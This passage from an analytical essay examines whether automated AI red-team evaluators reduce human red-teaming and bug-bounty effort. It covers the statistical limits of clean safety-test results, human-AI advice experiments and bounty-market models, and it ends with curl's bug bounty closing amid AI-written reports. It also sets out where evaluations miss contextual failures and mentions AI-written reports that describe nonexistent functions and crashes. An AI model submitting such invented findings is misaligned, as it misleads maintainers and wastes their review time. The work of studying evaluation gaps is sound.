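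The loss is only 0.6%, so the example shows that the effect is possible but not that it is large. The effect also requires unequal stakes and at least four categories, both of which someone who sorts reports of AI failures usually has.

### How far a clean result should lower belief

The reviewer in these examples knows exactly what a clean result means. In the release review, the machine never misses a severe flaw, so a clean result lowers the probability she assigns to one from 10% to zero. Real tests can't rule out flaws this way, and Kaur (2026) calculates how much they can show in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. She works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security company.

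Her *evidential ceiling* is the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a system is unsafe, given a fixed budget for testing. No result argues for safety more strongly than a clean one, and a clean result multiplies the odds by

[(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

where *p*ᵤ is the rate at which an unsafe system produces harmful answers, *p*ₛ is the rate for an acceptable system, and *n* is the number of independent tests. Kaur takes 520 prompts, the size of a widely used benchmark called AdvBench, and compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. The factor is 0.77. Somebody who thought it 50% likely that the system was unsafe should still think it 44% likely after 520 harmless answers.

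The same benchmark is quite informative about a more common harm. If the two rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the factor is 0.07, and a belief of 50% should fall to about 7%.

These numbers depend on the comparison. Kaur compares an unsafe system with one that does harm half as often. If the alternative is a system that never does harm, the factor for the rarer harm is 0.59 instead of 0.77, and belief that the system is unsafe should fall from 50% to 37%, which is still far from reassuring.

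An automated evaluator can run many more than 520 tests. Suppose someone starts at even odds that a system is unsafe and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as a needless delay. Under Kaur's decision rule, they need a clean result that divides those odds by 100. That takes 9,204 prompts for a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000. Software can run that many, but the formula holds only if the tests are independent, and benchmark prompts often come in families written from one template. With 25 prompts to a family and a correlation of only 0.1 between their results, a set of prompts provides as much evidence as an independent set 29% of its size.

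When an evaluator adapts its attacks, a hundred prompts, each chosen in light of the last answer, count as one trial because they aren't independent of each other. How strongly a failed campaign suggests that a system is acceptable depends on how much more often such campaigns succeed against unsafe systems than against acceptable ones. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones, a single failure divides the odds that the system is unsafe by nine. If it would succeed against 90% and 85%, a failure divides those odds by only 1.5. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a failed attack reassuring. To estimate that rate, a laboratory has to run the evaluator on a system known to have the flaw. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build such systems but almost never report the rate.

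The same formula covers contextual failures. If an evaluator can't elicit a failure even from a system that has it, both success rates are zero and the factor is 1, however many tests it runs. A bounty hunter who understood this wouldn't lower her estimated chance of finding contextual failures after a clean result.

This protects her from a mistake in reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee that she keeps searching. In the release review, the clean result raised the reviewer's estimate of the chance of a minor flaw from 30% to 33%. She understood the evidence correctly, but she stopped checking because a minor flaw alone wasn't worth an investigation.

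### Who pays for the checking

In the model, a single decision-maker pays for the investigation and bears the consequences of the decision. By her own standard, the machine in the release review does no harm, since it more than doubles net value. If her decision affected nobody else, there would be no reason to want her to keep checking.

This holds in general with entropy costs, because advice can never lower net value under them. Other measures of uncertainty don't guarantee this. Chen and colleagues construct a case with the same payoffs but a different prior, machine and measure, in which gross value falls by 22.5% and net value by 21.1%. The same investigation may take more effort once advice has changed someone's beliefs, if she can't ignore what she has learned.

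Where net value does rise, the machine is a worry only if the decision affects other people. Suppose every payoff in the release review is worth *k* times as much to the public as to the reviewer. The machine then lowers the value of decisions to the public by 0.064 × *k* and saves 0.244 in checking, so it does net harm only if *k* exceeds 3.8. That seems easy to exceed for a product with millions of users. But the public may weigh the flaws differently. If it values holding back a severe flaw at more than about 7.4, instead of 3, the same machine improves decisions even without counting the savings, because it catches the 14% of severe flaws that the reviewer missed.

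A bounty hunter fits the model less well than a reviewer does, because she bears few of the consequences of a missed failure.

The model also fixes the list of possible states in advance, so an investigation can't turn up a kind of harm that nobody had thought of, which is where Gaikwad thinks people are most needed. The reviewer decides only once, so she gives no weight to the tests and experience she might gain from checking a system that turns out to be sound. In practice, these can help with checking the next system.

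## Experiments on human effort with machine advice

Premise 3 is that people respond to a lower return by searching less, rather than by searching elsewhere. Three experiments have measured how hard people work when a machine advises them, though none of the participants were looking for AI failures. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky paid members of the public to check facts. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell’Acqua hired professional recruiters to judge job applications. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had radiologists read chest X-rays.

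| People advised | Accuracy of the machine alone | Change in time per case | Correct decisions, without and with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 73% | −8% | 69% and 72% |
| Recruiters, weaker machine | 75% | +50% | 72% and 75% |
| Recruiters, better machine | 85% | −7%, could be chance | 72% and 74% |
| Recruiters, near-perfect machine | Over 99% | −7%, could be chance | 72% and 85% |
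| Radiologists | Better than 78% of them | +4% | No clear change |

Time per case clearly fell in only one of the five comparisons, and there by 8%.

### Fact-checkers and the machine's confidence

Agarwal and colleagues recruited fact-checkers from Prolific, a gig-work platform, for two rounds in 2024. In the first round, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and in the second, about 2,000 people judged 40 each. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and about 65% of them were true. For each statement, participants saw GPT-4o's estimate of the probability that it was true and a link to a Google search. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer and a chance of winning $20 that rose with their accuracy. The researchers recorded the time spent on each statement, whether the participant clicked the link, and whether they reported using an outside source.

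In the first round, people spent about 40% less time on a statement when the machine rated it as certain to be true than when it rated it as equally likely to be true or false. Part of that gap may arise because statements with more confident ratings also seem to be slightly easier for people.

The second round removes this problem, because the same people judged some statements with the machine's estimate and others without it. Seeing the estimate cut the average time from 48.3 to 44.6 seconds. With the estimate, people used an outside source for 63% of statements, down from 69%, and clicked the link for 37%, down from 42%. They saved about seven seconds when the machine gave a statement more than a 75% chance of being true, and about four when it gave less than 25%. In between, they saved one second, which could be due to chance.

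The participants didn't move the time they saved to the statements where the machine was unsure, and they used outside sources slightly less often on those. This is weaker evidence for the second half of premise 3 than it looks, because they had little reason to move the time. They had no fixed amount of it to divide among the statements, so they could spend whatever they saved on something else. A bounty hunter who has set aside a month for one model does have a fixed amount of time to divide.

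The loss of effort also did little damage. People with the estimate classified 72.3% of statements correctly, compared with 68.9% without it. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how often participants' own evidence alone would have given the right answer. Showing the estimate lowered that rate by 0.1 percentage points overall, indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points on statements that the machine rated as probably false. These figures assume that the three recorded measures capture all the effort that matters.

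### The function V(x) and the rule for automating

The main tool in the fact-checking study is a function, V(*x*). It is the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a machine estimate of *x*. The estimate has to be calibrated, meaning that of all the statements given a 70% chance of being true, about 70% are true. Someone who simply followed the machine would call a statement true whenever *x* is above one half, and would be right with probability

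max(*x*, 1 − *x*)

At *x* = 0.5, V is 0.62, so people improve on the machine when it does no better than chance. At *x* = 0.81, V is 0.79, and people would do slightly better by following the machine. When *x* is below 0.33 or above 0.69, people who see the machine's estimate do worse than the machine alone.

People under-respond to advice in this way mostly because they trust their own evidence too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the tendency to underrate the machine would raise it by only 0.1. Overconfidence was greatest among people who hadn't consulted any outside source, so people may also stop searching early because a quick look has made them too sure.

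The graph of V plays the same role as the graph of gross value in Chen and colleagues' theory. The estimated V is approximately convex, and a statistical test did not reject convexity, so more precise advice shouldn't lower accuracy on average in this experiment. But the theory already predicts this for true-or-false questions, which have only two possible states, and the experiment doesn't test cases with three states.

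V also gives a rule for dividing the work. The machine decides alone when its estimate is below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people decide the rest after seeing the estimate. In the second round, this policy classified 74.9% of statements correctly. Full automation would have classified 73.3% correctly, and people who saw the machine's estimate on every statement got 72.3% right. A version of the policy that hid the estimate from people and used slightly different cut-offs reached 74.7%. Nearly all the gain over full automation therefore came from choosing who decides each statement, rather than from showing people the estimate.

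Under this policy, accuracy rose and human time fell to an average of 20.0 seconds per statement, counting the automated ones as zero, from 44.6 seconds when people decided everything with advice. A little under half of the statements went to people, so they still spent around 44 seconds on each one they saw and did not become careless when the easy cases were automated.

If people respond only to the probability they are shown, and not to how the system produced it, researchers can use V to predict the results of untried policies. Predictions from the first round were within 1.6 points of the results for all five policies in the second. Agarwal and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o's estimates with those of GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 model, without running new human trials. With web access, Sol alone classified 86.4% of statements correctly. The rule would still send 13.9% of statements to people,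 down from 45.5%, but their work would raise accuracy by only about 0.4 points. If people decided every statement with Sol's advice, accuracy would fall to 83.0%.

Applied to AI testing, the rule would let the evaluator settle the cases where its confidence is high and send the doubtful ones to people. This would probably work for pattern failures. Contextual failures are harder, because an evaluator that doesn't detect a harm will rate the conversation clean with high confidence, and the conversation won't reach the people who might have noticed the harm. Calibration doesn't solve this unless the developer calibrates the evaluator on failures of the same kind, which somebody has to find first.

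### Recruiters with better and worse advice

The fact-checking results suggest that crowding out occurs but is weak. Dell'Acqua's experiment is often cited as evidence of a stronger effect. Its title refers to drivers who stop paying attention because their car drives itself well.

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters on a freelance platform for an hour each, at their usual rates, which averaged about $40. They could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each recruiter reviewed 44 applications for a software job and judged whether each applicant's mathematical ability was above a threshold. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. The first 12 applications were practice, with feedback. The analysis covers the other 32 and includes only the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check.

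Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to one of three machines or to none, and told them how accurate their machine was. He measured effort by the seconds spent on each application and by clicks, since recruiters had to click to reveal each part of an applicant's record.

Recruiters without a machine spent 20.2 seconds per application, those with the better machine spent about 19, and those with the weaker machine spent about 30. The claim that better advice reduces effort comes from comparing the two machine groups, where recruiters with the better machine spent 38% less time. That difference exists because the weaker advice made people slower. Compared with no machine, the better one did not measurably reduce effort. The number of clicks was about the same in every group, so recruiters with the weaker machine looked for longer but not in more places.

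Dell'Acqua also reports that the recruiters made better decisions with the weaker machine, but this result depends on the measure. They made the right choice 75.4% of the time with the weaker machine and 74.4% with the better one, a difference that could easily be chance (*p* = 0.52). On a ten-point scale that also counts their confidence, they scored about 0.2 points higher with the weaker machine, which is on the edge of statistical significance (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

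Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate but is more optimistic about the difference in time. He points out that the two groups received different descriptions as well as different machines. Dell'Acqua told one group that the machine had been performing "very well" and had made "a few mistakes", and told the other that it had been performing "well" and had made "some mistakes". This wording could have changed how long people looked. Collins would like a replication that mixes the descriptions and the machines.

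His other objection is harder to answer. The better machine was right 85% of the time, and recruiters who used it were right 74% of the time. A recruiter who paid no attention and accepted every recommendation would have been right more often than nearly all the recruiters who paid attention. Even recruiters who were told that their machine was right more than 99% of the time were right only 85% of the time. Like the fact-checkers, the recruiters overrode good advice too often.

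Dell'Acqua's theory is still useful because it shows when better advice could lower accuracy, even with only two possible states. In his model, checking always gives the right answer but lowers the recruiter's payoff by a fixed amount. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1, checking subtracts 0.2, and either answer is equally likely at the start. If the machine is right 75% of the time, following it is worth 0.75 and checking is worth 0.8, so she checks and is always right. If the machine is right 85% of the time, following it is worth 0.85, so she follows it and is wrong 15% of the time.

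This is consistent with the guarantee for two states, which assumed that people can do as much or as little checking as they like. Here they must check fully or not at all. Some searches for AI failures are probably all-or-nothing too. For example, a bounty hunter may need a week to learn how a hospital uses a chatbot before she can find any failures there, so she may gain nothing if she stops halfway.

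The fact-checking experiment is the closest to a second test of this idea, although its task and participants were different. More confident advice again reduced effort, but accuracy didn't fall. Agarwal and colleagues also re-estimated V in their second round and couldn't distinguish the new estimate from the first. There is therefore better evidence that effort falls slightly than that people decide worse with a better adviser.

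### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

Advice can also fail to help people who keep working just as hard. The radiology experiment involved 227 doctors, most of them recruited through companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals. They judged chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. Depending on the treatment, they also saw a machine's probabilities for each condition, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The researchers paid the companies $7.50 to $13 per reading, and the companies also paid their doctors per reading. A random subset of doctors could earn a $120 bonus for accuracy. The 33 doctors at a Vietnamese hospital group received no payment.

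Agarwal and colleagues recorded the doctors' active time and clicks without drawing attention to the recording. The doctors spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, and the machine's advice added about 4%. That time includes reading the machine's output, so they may have spent slightly less time looking at the X-ray itself, but there is no sign that they stopped looking at it. The accuracy bonus didn't significantly change how the advice affected them.

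The machine was more accurate than 78% of the doctors, measured against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists. With its advice, the doctors' estimates moved 18% closer to the machine's but were no more accurate on average. The advice made doctors more accurate when the machine rated a condition as very unlikely, and less accurate when the machine's estimate was uncertain.

The explanation that best fits the data is that doctors made two errors. They gave the machine's evidence too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two as independent, although both came from the same image. The first error can't make advice harmful by itself, because a doctor who underweights good evidence still moves in the right direction, though not far enough.

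Suppose a doctor starts at even odds that a patient has a condition, and a shadow on the X-ray raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%. She would treat only if she were more than 80% sure. The machine also reports 3 to 1, based on the same shadow. The report adds no new information, so she should stay at 75%. If she treats it as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by three again, reaches 9 to 1, or 90%, and treats a patient she should not have treated. The advice makes her decision worse even though she works just as hard as she would have without it.

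The same mistake could lead someone to stop searching for failures too early. Suppose a red-teamer starts at even odds that a model has a certain flaw. She tries the well-known attacks and they fail, which halves the odds, so she now thinks the flaw is 33% likely. An automated evaluator then reports a clean result from the same attacks. If she counts this as fresh evidence, she halves the odds again, to a 20% chance. Kaur's warning about families of similar prompts also applies when a person tests one prompt in a family and a machine tests another. The error is probably common, because evaluators often use attacks that people invented.

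It is unclear how much weight people would give such a clean result. In the fact-checking paper, Agarwal and colleagues compare fact-checkers with radiologists. In their formula, someone who correctly combines two independent sources gives each a weight of 1. Fact-checkers gave their own evidence a weight of 1.6 and the machine's 0.8, while radiologists gave theirs 0.87 and the machine's 0.26. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to it. If so, experienced red-teamers may discount a clean result and keep searching.

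Clinical history, unlike the machine's advice, improved the doctors' accuracy, bringing their estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. A shadow on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood, and knowing whether the patient has had a persistent cough helps a doctor tell which. The machine had been trained only on images, so its predictions did not take clinical history into account. Finding contextual failures requires this kind of knowledge.

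For most patients, the best policy was to let either the doctor or the machine decide alone. Joint decisions would have been best far more often if doctors had combined the evidence correctly.

### Rare failures among those that remain

Psychologists have found that people doing visual searches, such as looking for weapons in images of luggage, miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. An automated evaluator that removes the common failures makes failures rarer for the people who search after it, so they could miss a larger share of those that remain.

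In the earlier illustration, a machine finds 73 of a model's 100 failures. If each failure appears in a different one of 1,000 conversations, a person who reads them before the machine runs meets a failure in one out of ten. After the machine removes the 73 conversations in which it found failures, she meets one in about 34. If rarity affects her as it affects people who look for weapons, she will miss a larger share of the failures even if she reads as many conversations. The illustration assumed that people find 40% of contextual failures whether or not a machine has run first, and that figure may be too high when one has.

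The fact-checking experiment couldn't have revealed this problem because neither answer was rare. When the machine handled the cases it was confident about and people decided the rest without seeing its estimates, 57% of the statements they received were true. The visual search findings may not fully transfer to red-teaming, since people in those studies look for a known kind of object in a single picture. A red-teamer can look for conversations where failures are more likely, and she often writes the conversation herself.

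### Whether the results carry over to red-teaming

A study comparing red-teamers' effort with and without an automated evaluator would test premise 3 directly, but none seems to have been published. Feffer and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 of them manual, and listed incentives among thirteen ways the instructions vary. The incentives range from fixed payment and prize money to appeals to contribute to AI safety. Their own experiment used AI attackers, so it couldn't show how people respond to these incentives.

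Red-teaming differs from the three experiments in ways that could make crowding out either stronger or weaker. Participants had to answer every case, so the least they could do was answer quickly, whereas a bounty hunter can do nothing. The experiments also measured how hard people worked on the cases they were given, while much of the worry about premise 3 is that people will leave.

Search is also open-ended. Chouldechova and colleagues describe manual red teaming as critical for surfacing new attack vectors, so a red-teamer has to decide which cases to test. She could use an evaluator's report to see what it has already covered and look elsewhere, but the fact-checkers and recruiters worked through a fixed set of cases. They also learned from feedback, which the fact-checkers got after every statement and the recruiters got during practice. A red-teamer who misses a failure usually never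 finds out, so she has less chance to learn when a clean result is misleading.

Payment may be the largest difference between the fact-checkers and bounty hunters. A fact-checker who copied a correct answer from the machine earned the same 35 cents as one who spent five minutes finding it. A bounty hunter can be paid only for failures that the machine missed. This could lead her to look for contextual failures, or persuade her that too few failures are left to be worth the effort.

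An experiment could separate these responses by giving a random half of a group of red-teamers an evaluator's report before they start. The organisers would pay only for new findings, let people quit whenever they liked, and record where and for how long they searched. They could also plant some contextual failures in the model and count how many each half missed.

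## How a machine rival changes the return to bounty hunting

Until somebody runs that experiment, economic theory is the best guide to how bounty hunters would respond. It can at least show what they would do if they cared only about money.

### Who takes part when only one finder gets the prize

*Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan, 2023) models a crowd looking for a single object, such as a flaw in a program. Each hunter knows her own search cost but not the others'. She chooses only whether to search, not how hard. Everyone who searches has the same chance of finding the flaw, and the bounty programme gives the prize to one of the finders at random.

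A hunter takes part if her cost is below a threshold, *c**, which satisfies

*c** = prize × (chance that someone finds the flaw) ÷ (expected number of searchers)

Because all searchers are equally likely to win, the last two terms together give each one's chance of winning.

Suppose there are two hunters, the prize is $2,000, a search succeeds half the time, and each hunter's cost is equally likely to be anything from zero to $1,000. Each hunter then takes part if their cost is below a threshold of $800, which happens 80% of the time, and someone finds the flaw 64% of the time. If the prize falls to $1,000, the threshold drops to $444 and the chance that someone finds the flaw drops to 40%. Raising the prize above about $2,700 doesn't increase that chance further, because both hunters already take part.

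Inviting more people doesn't always help, because each newcomer lowers the others' chance of winning. Gersbach and colleagues give examples in which adding a third and a fourth hunter makes it less likely that anyone finds the flaw. Even an unlimited crowd can miss it if searching costs everyone something. In one of their examples, converted here into dollars, the prize is $2,000, each search succeeds half the time, and searching costs each person between $500 and $2,500. With an unlimited crowd, about three people search on average, and someone finds the flaw 80% of the time.

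They then add a searcher who looks whatever the cost. They have an in-house expert in mind, but an automated evaluator also fits. Adding this searcher always discourages some hunters, and the total chance of success can rise or fall. If the programme keeps the prize whenever the machine succeeds, hunters respond as if the prize had been cut by a percentage equal to the machine's chance of success.

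Suppose the machine succeeds half the time. In the example with two hunters, each takes part 44% of the time instead of 80%, but the total chance of success rises from 64% to 70%. In the unlimited crowd, everyone leaves, because even a hunter with no human competitors would expect only $500 (half of half of $2,000), which is the lowest cost anyone has. The total chance of success falls from 80% to 50%, and the machine would have to succeed 80% of the time to make up for the hunters who left. The examples differ mainly in whether some hunters would search for almost no pay.

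*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024), a follow-up paper about planting flaws on purpose, extends the model to several flaws at once. In the extended model, each hunter adds up her expected winnings from all the flaws and then decides once whether to search. A machine that finds the easy flaws can therefore also stop hunters from searching for the hard ones.

*Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (Oyama, Kamba and Ota, 2026) uses a model in which hunters can also choose how hard to work. A hunter's expected reward is always twice the cost of her effort, and people keep joining until the difference just covers a fixed cost of taking part, such as the time it takes to meet a platform's rules. Her effort therefore depends on that fixed cost and not on the prize, so a machine that shrank the expected prize would reduce the number of hunters, but those who stayed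 would work as hard as before.

### One hunter and one machine

The following illustration, with invented numbers, lets a single hunter choose her hours. A target has one failure. If she sets aside *e* hours, she finds it with probability 1 − exp(−*e*/10). An hour costs her $50 and the bounty is $2,000. The machine finds the failure first with probability *a*, and she learns whether it did only when she submits her own report. Her expected profit is

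(1 − *a*) × 2000 × (1 − exp(−*e*/10)) − 50*e*

She should keep adding hours until the last one brings in exactly what it costs, which means

(1 − *a*) × 200 × exp(−*e*/10) = 50

and therefore

*e* = 10 ln((1 − *a*) × 2000/500)

If *a* is 0.75 or more, even the first hour isn't worth its cost.

| Chance that the machine finds it first | Hours she searches | Chance that anyone finds it | Average bounty paid | Her average profit |
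|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.9 | 75% | $1,500 | $807 |
| 25% | 11.0 | 75% | $1,000 | $451 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 75% | $500 | $153 |
| 75% | 0 | 75% | $0 | $0 |
| 90% | 0 | 90% | $0 | $0 |

The third column stays the same until the machine passes 75%. The chance that neither of them finds the failure is (1 − *a*) × exp(−*e*/10), and under the condition for her last hour, she stops searching when this falls to 50/200, or 25%. Until then, a better machine makes her stop sooner, which saves her time and the developer's money but doesn't increase detection.

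This exact balance depends on the bounty staying the same when the machine arrives, the bounty hunter knowing how good the machine is, and the failures it misses being no harder for her to find than the ones it catches. If the missed failures are harder to find, the total can fall.

She also commits to her hours in advance. If she could stop as soon as she found the failure, then however long she had already searched, she would need ten more hours on average, costing $500. She would then search until she succeeded if *a* was below 0.75, and never start if it was above. Improving the machine from 74% to 76% would therefore lower the chance that she or the machine finds the failure from 100% to 76%.

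### Failures that the machine seldom finds

If the failure is contextual and the machine finds it first only 5% of the time, the hunter still searches for 13.4 hours, almost as long as she would with no machine. If she can tell which targets have contextual failures, she can search only those.

The result is worse if she can't tell which kind of failure a target has. Suppose half the targets have a pattern failure, which the machine finds first 95% of the time, and half have a contextual one, which it finds first 5% of the time. On average, the machine finds the failure first half the time, so she spends 6.9 hours on every target. Together they still find 75% of all failures, so a developer who tracked only the total would see no change. But they find 97.5% of the pattern failures and 52.5% of the contextual ones, whereas she would have found 75% of each without the machine.

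Competition can also push people towards neglected areas. Suppose a product has a failure with a $3,000 bounty in a popular area and one with a $1,000 bounty in an obscure area. Two hunters each have time to search one area and are sure to find the failure there. Both choose the popular area, because an even chance of $3,000 is worth more than a certain $1,000, and the obscure failure stays in the product. If a machine has already covered the popular area, only the obscure one still offers a bounty. At least one hunter will search there, but only if the search costs less than $1,000. Premise 3 therefore depends partly on what the developer pays for failures in areas the machine doesn't cover.

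*Intense Competition can Drive Selfish Explorers to Optimize Coverage* (2018) shows that when searchers earn a reward only if nobody else has picked the same place, their self-interested choices produce the best coverage they can reach without coordinating. Under this rule, each hunter in the example would choose the popular area three quarters of the time, and the average value found would rise from $3,000 to $3,250.

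### The same software as a tool

If the original hunter has a tool that doubles her speed and no machine competes against her, she finds the failure with probability 1 − exp(−*e*/5). She searches for 10.4 hours instead of 13.9, but her chance of success rises from 75% to 87.5% and her average profit from $807 to $1,230. Her hours also fell when the machine was a rival, so a developer can't tell from hours alone whether automation is helping.

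A tool can also lead people to search when they otherwise wouldn't. If the bounty were only $500, the hunter wouldn't search without the tool, but would search for 3.5 hours with it. In the crowdsearch model, Gersbach and colleagues prove that raising every searcher's chance of success makes more people take part and makes a find more likely.

The developer and the hunter may well use the same underlying model, which gives her a tool as well as a rival. If the tool doubles her speed and the developer's machine finds the failure before she does half the time, she searches for 6.9 hours and the total chance of detection is again 87.5%. But this assumes that the tool also speeds up her search for failures that the developer's machine misses. If it finds only failures that the machine also finds, it will mostly help her produce duplicates.

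### Publishing the machine's finds first

In the illustration with a rival, the hunter wastes some of her hours on failures that the machine has already found. The developer could prevent this by running the machine first and announcing which targets it has flagged. If the machine finds half the failures, she would skip the flagged targets and spend 13.9 hours on each of the rest. Her average over all targets would still be 6.9 hours, but the share of failures found would rise from 75% to 87.5%.

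Publishing the machine's finds matters even more when a bounty hunter doesn't know whether a target has a failure. Suppose only half the targets have one, and the machine finds half of those. If its finds are secret, her chance of being first to find a failure on a given target is at most one in four. Her first hour is then worth exactly the $50 it costs, so she doesn't search.

If the developer publishes the machine's results first, a quarter of the targets are already flagged. One third of the remaining targets have a failure, and the bounty hunter spends 2.9 hours on each remaining target. The share of failures found rises from 50% to 62.5%. A clean result lowers her estimate of the chance that a target has a failure from one half to one third, but it makes searching more attractive because she no longer risks finding a failure the machine has already found. In this model, publishing first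 never reduces the share of failures found.

Halac, Kartik and Liu (2017), in *Contests for Experimentation*, reach a similar conclusion about contests in which nobody knows at the start whether success is possible. They find that when the winner takes the whole prize, announcing a success immediately works better than any other disclosure policy. But it is often better still to hide successes and share the prize among everyone who succeeds, because people in a public contest can see that nobody has succeeded yet and may conclude that there is nothing to find.

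A developer that publishes the failures its machine finds also has to avoid helping attackers. It could fix the failures first, or announce only which areas the machine has flagged.

### What a higher bounty achieves

When a machine finds the failure first in half of cases, the developer in the illustration pays an average of $500 per target instead of $1,500. If the developer doubles the bounty to $4,000, the hunter goes back to searching for 13.9 hours, the chance of detection rises to 87.5%, and the average payment returns to $1,500. The machine therefore improves detection if the developer spends the savings on larger bounties. Without the machine, doubling the bounty would achieve the same detection but raise the average payment to $3,500.

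Real hunters respond to bounties, though unevenly. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025) studied Google's main bounty programme, which raised its maximum reward for the most important targets from $31,337 to $101,010 in July 2024. Over the next six months, the average payment per bug was 177% higher than before, but the number of bugs rose only 37%, from about 35 to 48 a month. A 10% increase in pay therefore went with a 2% increase in bugs (an elasticity of 0.2).

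The response was much stronger for reports that reviewers marked as exceptional. These rose from 1.5 to 4.7 a month, an elasticity of 1.3 with a wide margin of error. The elasticity for bugs in the most important targets was also above 1. It was only 0.24 for bugs rated high or critical in severity, so the result depends on how one defines a valuable bug.

Wang and colleagues found that existing hunters turned towards the more important targets. The number of newcomers didn't change, but a small group of them was unusually productive. This is some evidence that hunters move towards higher rewards, as the optimists about premise 3 expect. But Google raised the top rewards without cutting the lowest, whereas a machine reduces what hunters can earn from the failures it finds, and some may quit bounty hunting instead of switching targets. Some of the productive newcomers may also have come from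 other companies' programmes, in which case Google gained partly at those companies' expense. The study ends before AI tools for finding bugs became common.

A machine that beats hunters to half the bugs they find would lower their expected reward as much as a 50% pay cut. If hunters responded to cuts as they did to Google's increase, such a machine would reduce their output of ordinary bugs by about 10% and of exceptional reports by about two thirds. This is a rough extrapolation, and it matters only if the machine also competes for exceptional finds. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes a later change to Google's Android and Chrome rewards as a move towards paying for the reports that provide the most security value.

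*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, which models bounties alongside a firm's own search, identifies cases in which the firm should cut the reward rather than raise it as more people take part.

### Who pays for duplicated work

A programme that pays only the first finder still pays for duplicate reports in the long run through the size of the prize, because hunters take part only if their expected winnings cover their costs. Gersbach and colleagues show that the expected payout equals the expected number of searchers multiplied by the threshold cost. In the example with two hunters, an average of 1.6 searchers times $800 gives $1,280, which is also 64% of the $2,000 prize. The programme pays enough to attract both hunters, though it needs only one to succeed.

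Reviewing duplicates also takes up the programme's time. Oyama and colleagues cite a study of the COVID-19 pandemic, when more people joined a bounty platform and valid duplicates rose disproportionately, which reduced the expected reward for good work. Even so, *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* concludes that policies to reduce duplicates can leave a firm worse off.

If the hunter plans her 13.9 hours assuming she has no rival, but a machine finds the failure first half the time, her average profit is $57 instead of the $807 she expected. Once she learns about the machine, she cuts her hours.

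A bounty hunter may also cut back her searching too far. A developer that keeps its machine's finds secret can reject her report as a duplicate, and she can't check whether it is one. Suppose the machine finds 25% of failures first, but a few rejections lead her to believe it finds 75%. She stops searching, and the chance that anyone finds a given failure falls from 75% to 25%.

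## What happened to software bug bounties in 2025 and 2026

Among real markets with a track record, bug bounties for ordinary software are the closest to a market for finding AI failures. Companies and volunteer projects pay outsiders who report vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could exploit. AI tools changed this market quickly in 2025 and 2026.

Software vulnerabilities are an imperfect comparison for AI failures. A vulnerability report can usually include steps to reproduce the flaw, and the program either crashes or it doesn't. A chatbot may give a harmful answer once in a thousand tries, and people may disagree about whether it was harmful. Anyone can also run a scanner over open-source code, while outsiders usually can't inspect a commercial model. So more of the search has probably been automated in software than in AI, and AI failures are probably harder to check. The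 closest software equivalent of a contextual failure is a "business logic" flaw, such as a refund process that customers can abuse. Such a flaw may not be visible from the code alone, because what the business intended isn't written there.

Press accounts of this period often mix three effects of AI on bounty hunters. AI systems competed with them by finding flaws first, but AI also helped them search faster. Other people submitted many invalid reports written by AI, which hurt bounty hunters less directly by leading programmes to slow down, become stricter or stop paying.

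### curl with and without a bounty

Daniel Stenberg leads development of curl, a free program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and servers. The project started its bug bounty in April 2019 and ended it on January 31, 2026, as he announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) on his blog, daniel.haxx.se.

Stenberg's reason was the large number of invalid reports. In earlier years, more than 15% of submissions identified real vulnerabilities. In 2025, submissions doubled and the share fell below 5%, according to a post by Stenberg quoted in Computer Weekly's *Vulnerability reports*. Early in 2026, seven reports arrived within 16 hours, and none identified a vulnerability. His slides for a later talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), include an example of an AI-written report about a function that didn't exist and a crash that had never happened.

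Reports fell at first when the project stopped paying for them, although Stenberg mentioned in his weekly email of February 12, 2026 that some AI-written junk still arrived. In March the project returned to HackerOne, the company that had hosted its bounty, but Stenberg said it would still pay nothing. By April, according to his *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and 15–16% were real vulnerabilities. Almost all the reports showed signs of AI help.

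The table converts these rates into yearly numbers, with the number of reports in 2024 set to 100.

| Period | Reports | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, with a bounty | 100 | About 15 | About 85 |
| 2025, with a bounty | 200 | Fewer than 10 | More than 190 |
| Spring 2026, no bounty | 400 | About 60 | About 340 |

Confirmed vulnerabilities fell by about a third in 2025 even though reports doubled. Crowding out could have caused this, but Stenberg suggested that hunters might already have found the easy flaws. The maintainers were also fixing flaws found by two AI analysers, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg wrote in his weekly email of October 17, 2025 that they had just finished a list of 809 possible problems from these tools, and that about 15% led to fixes.

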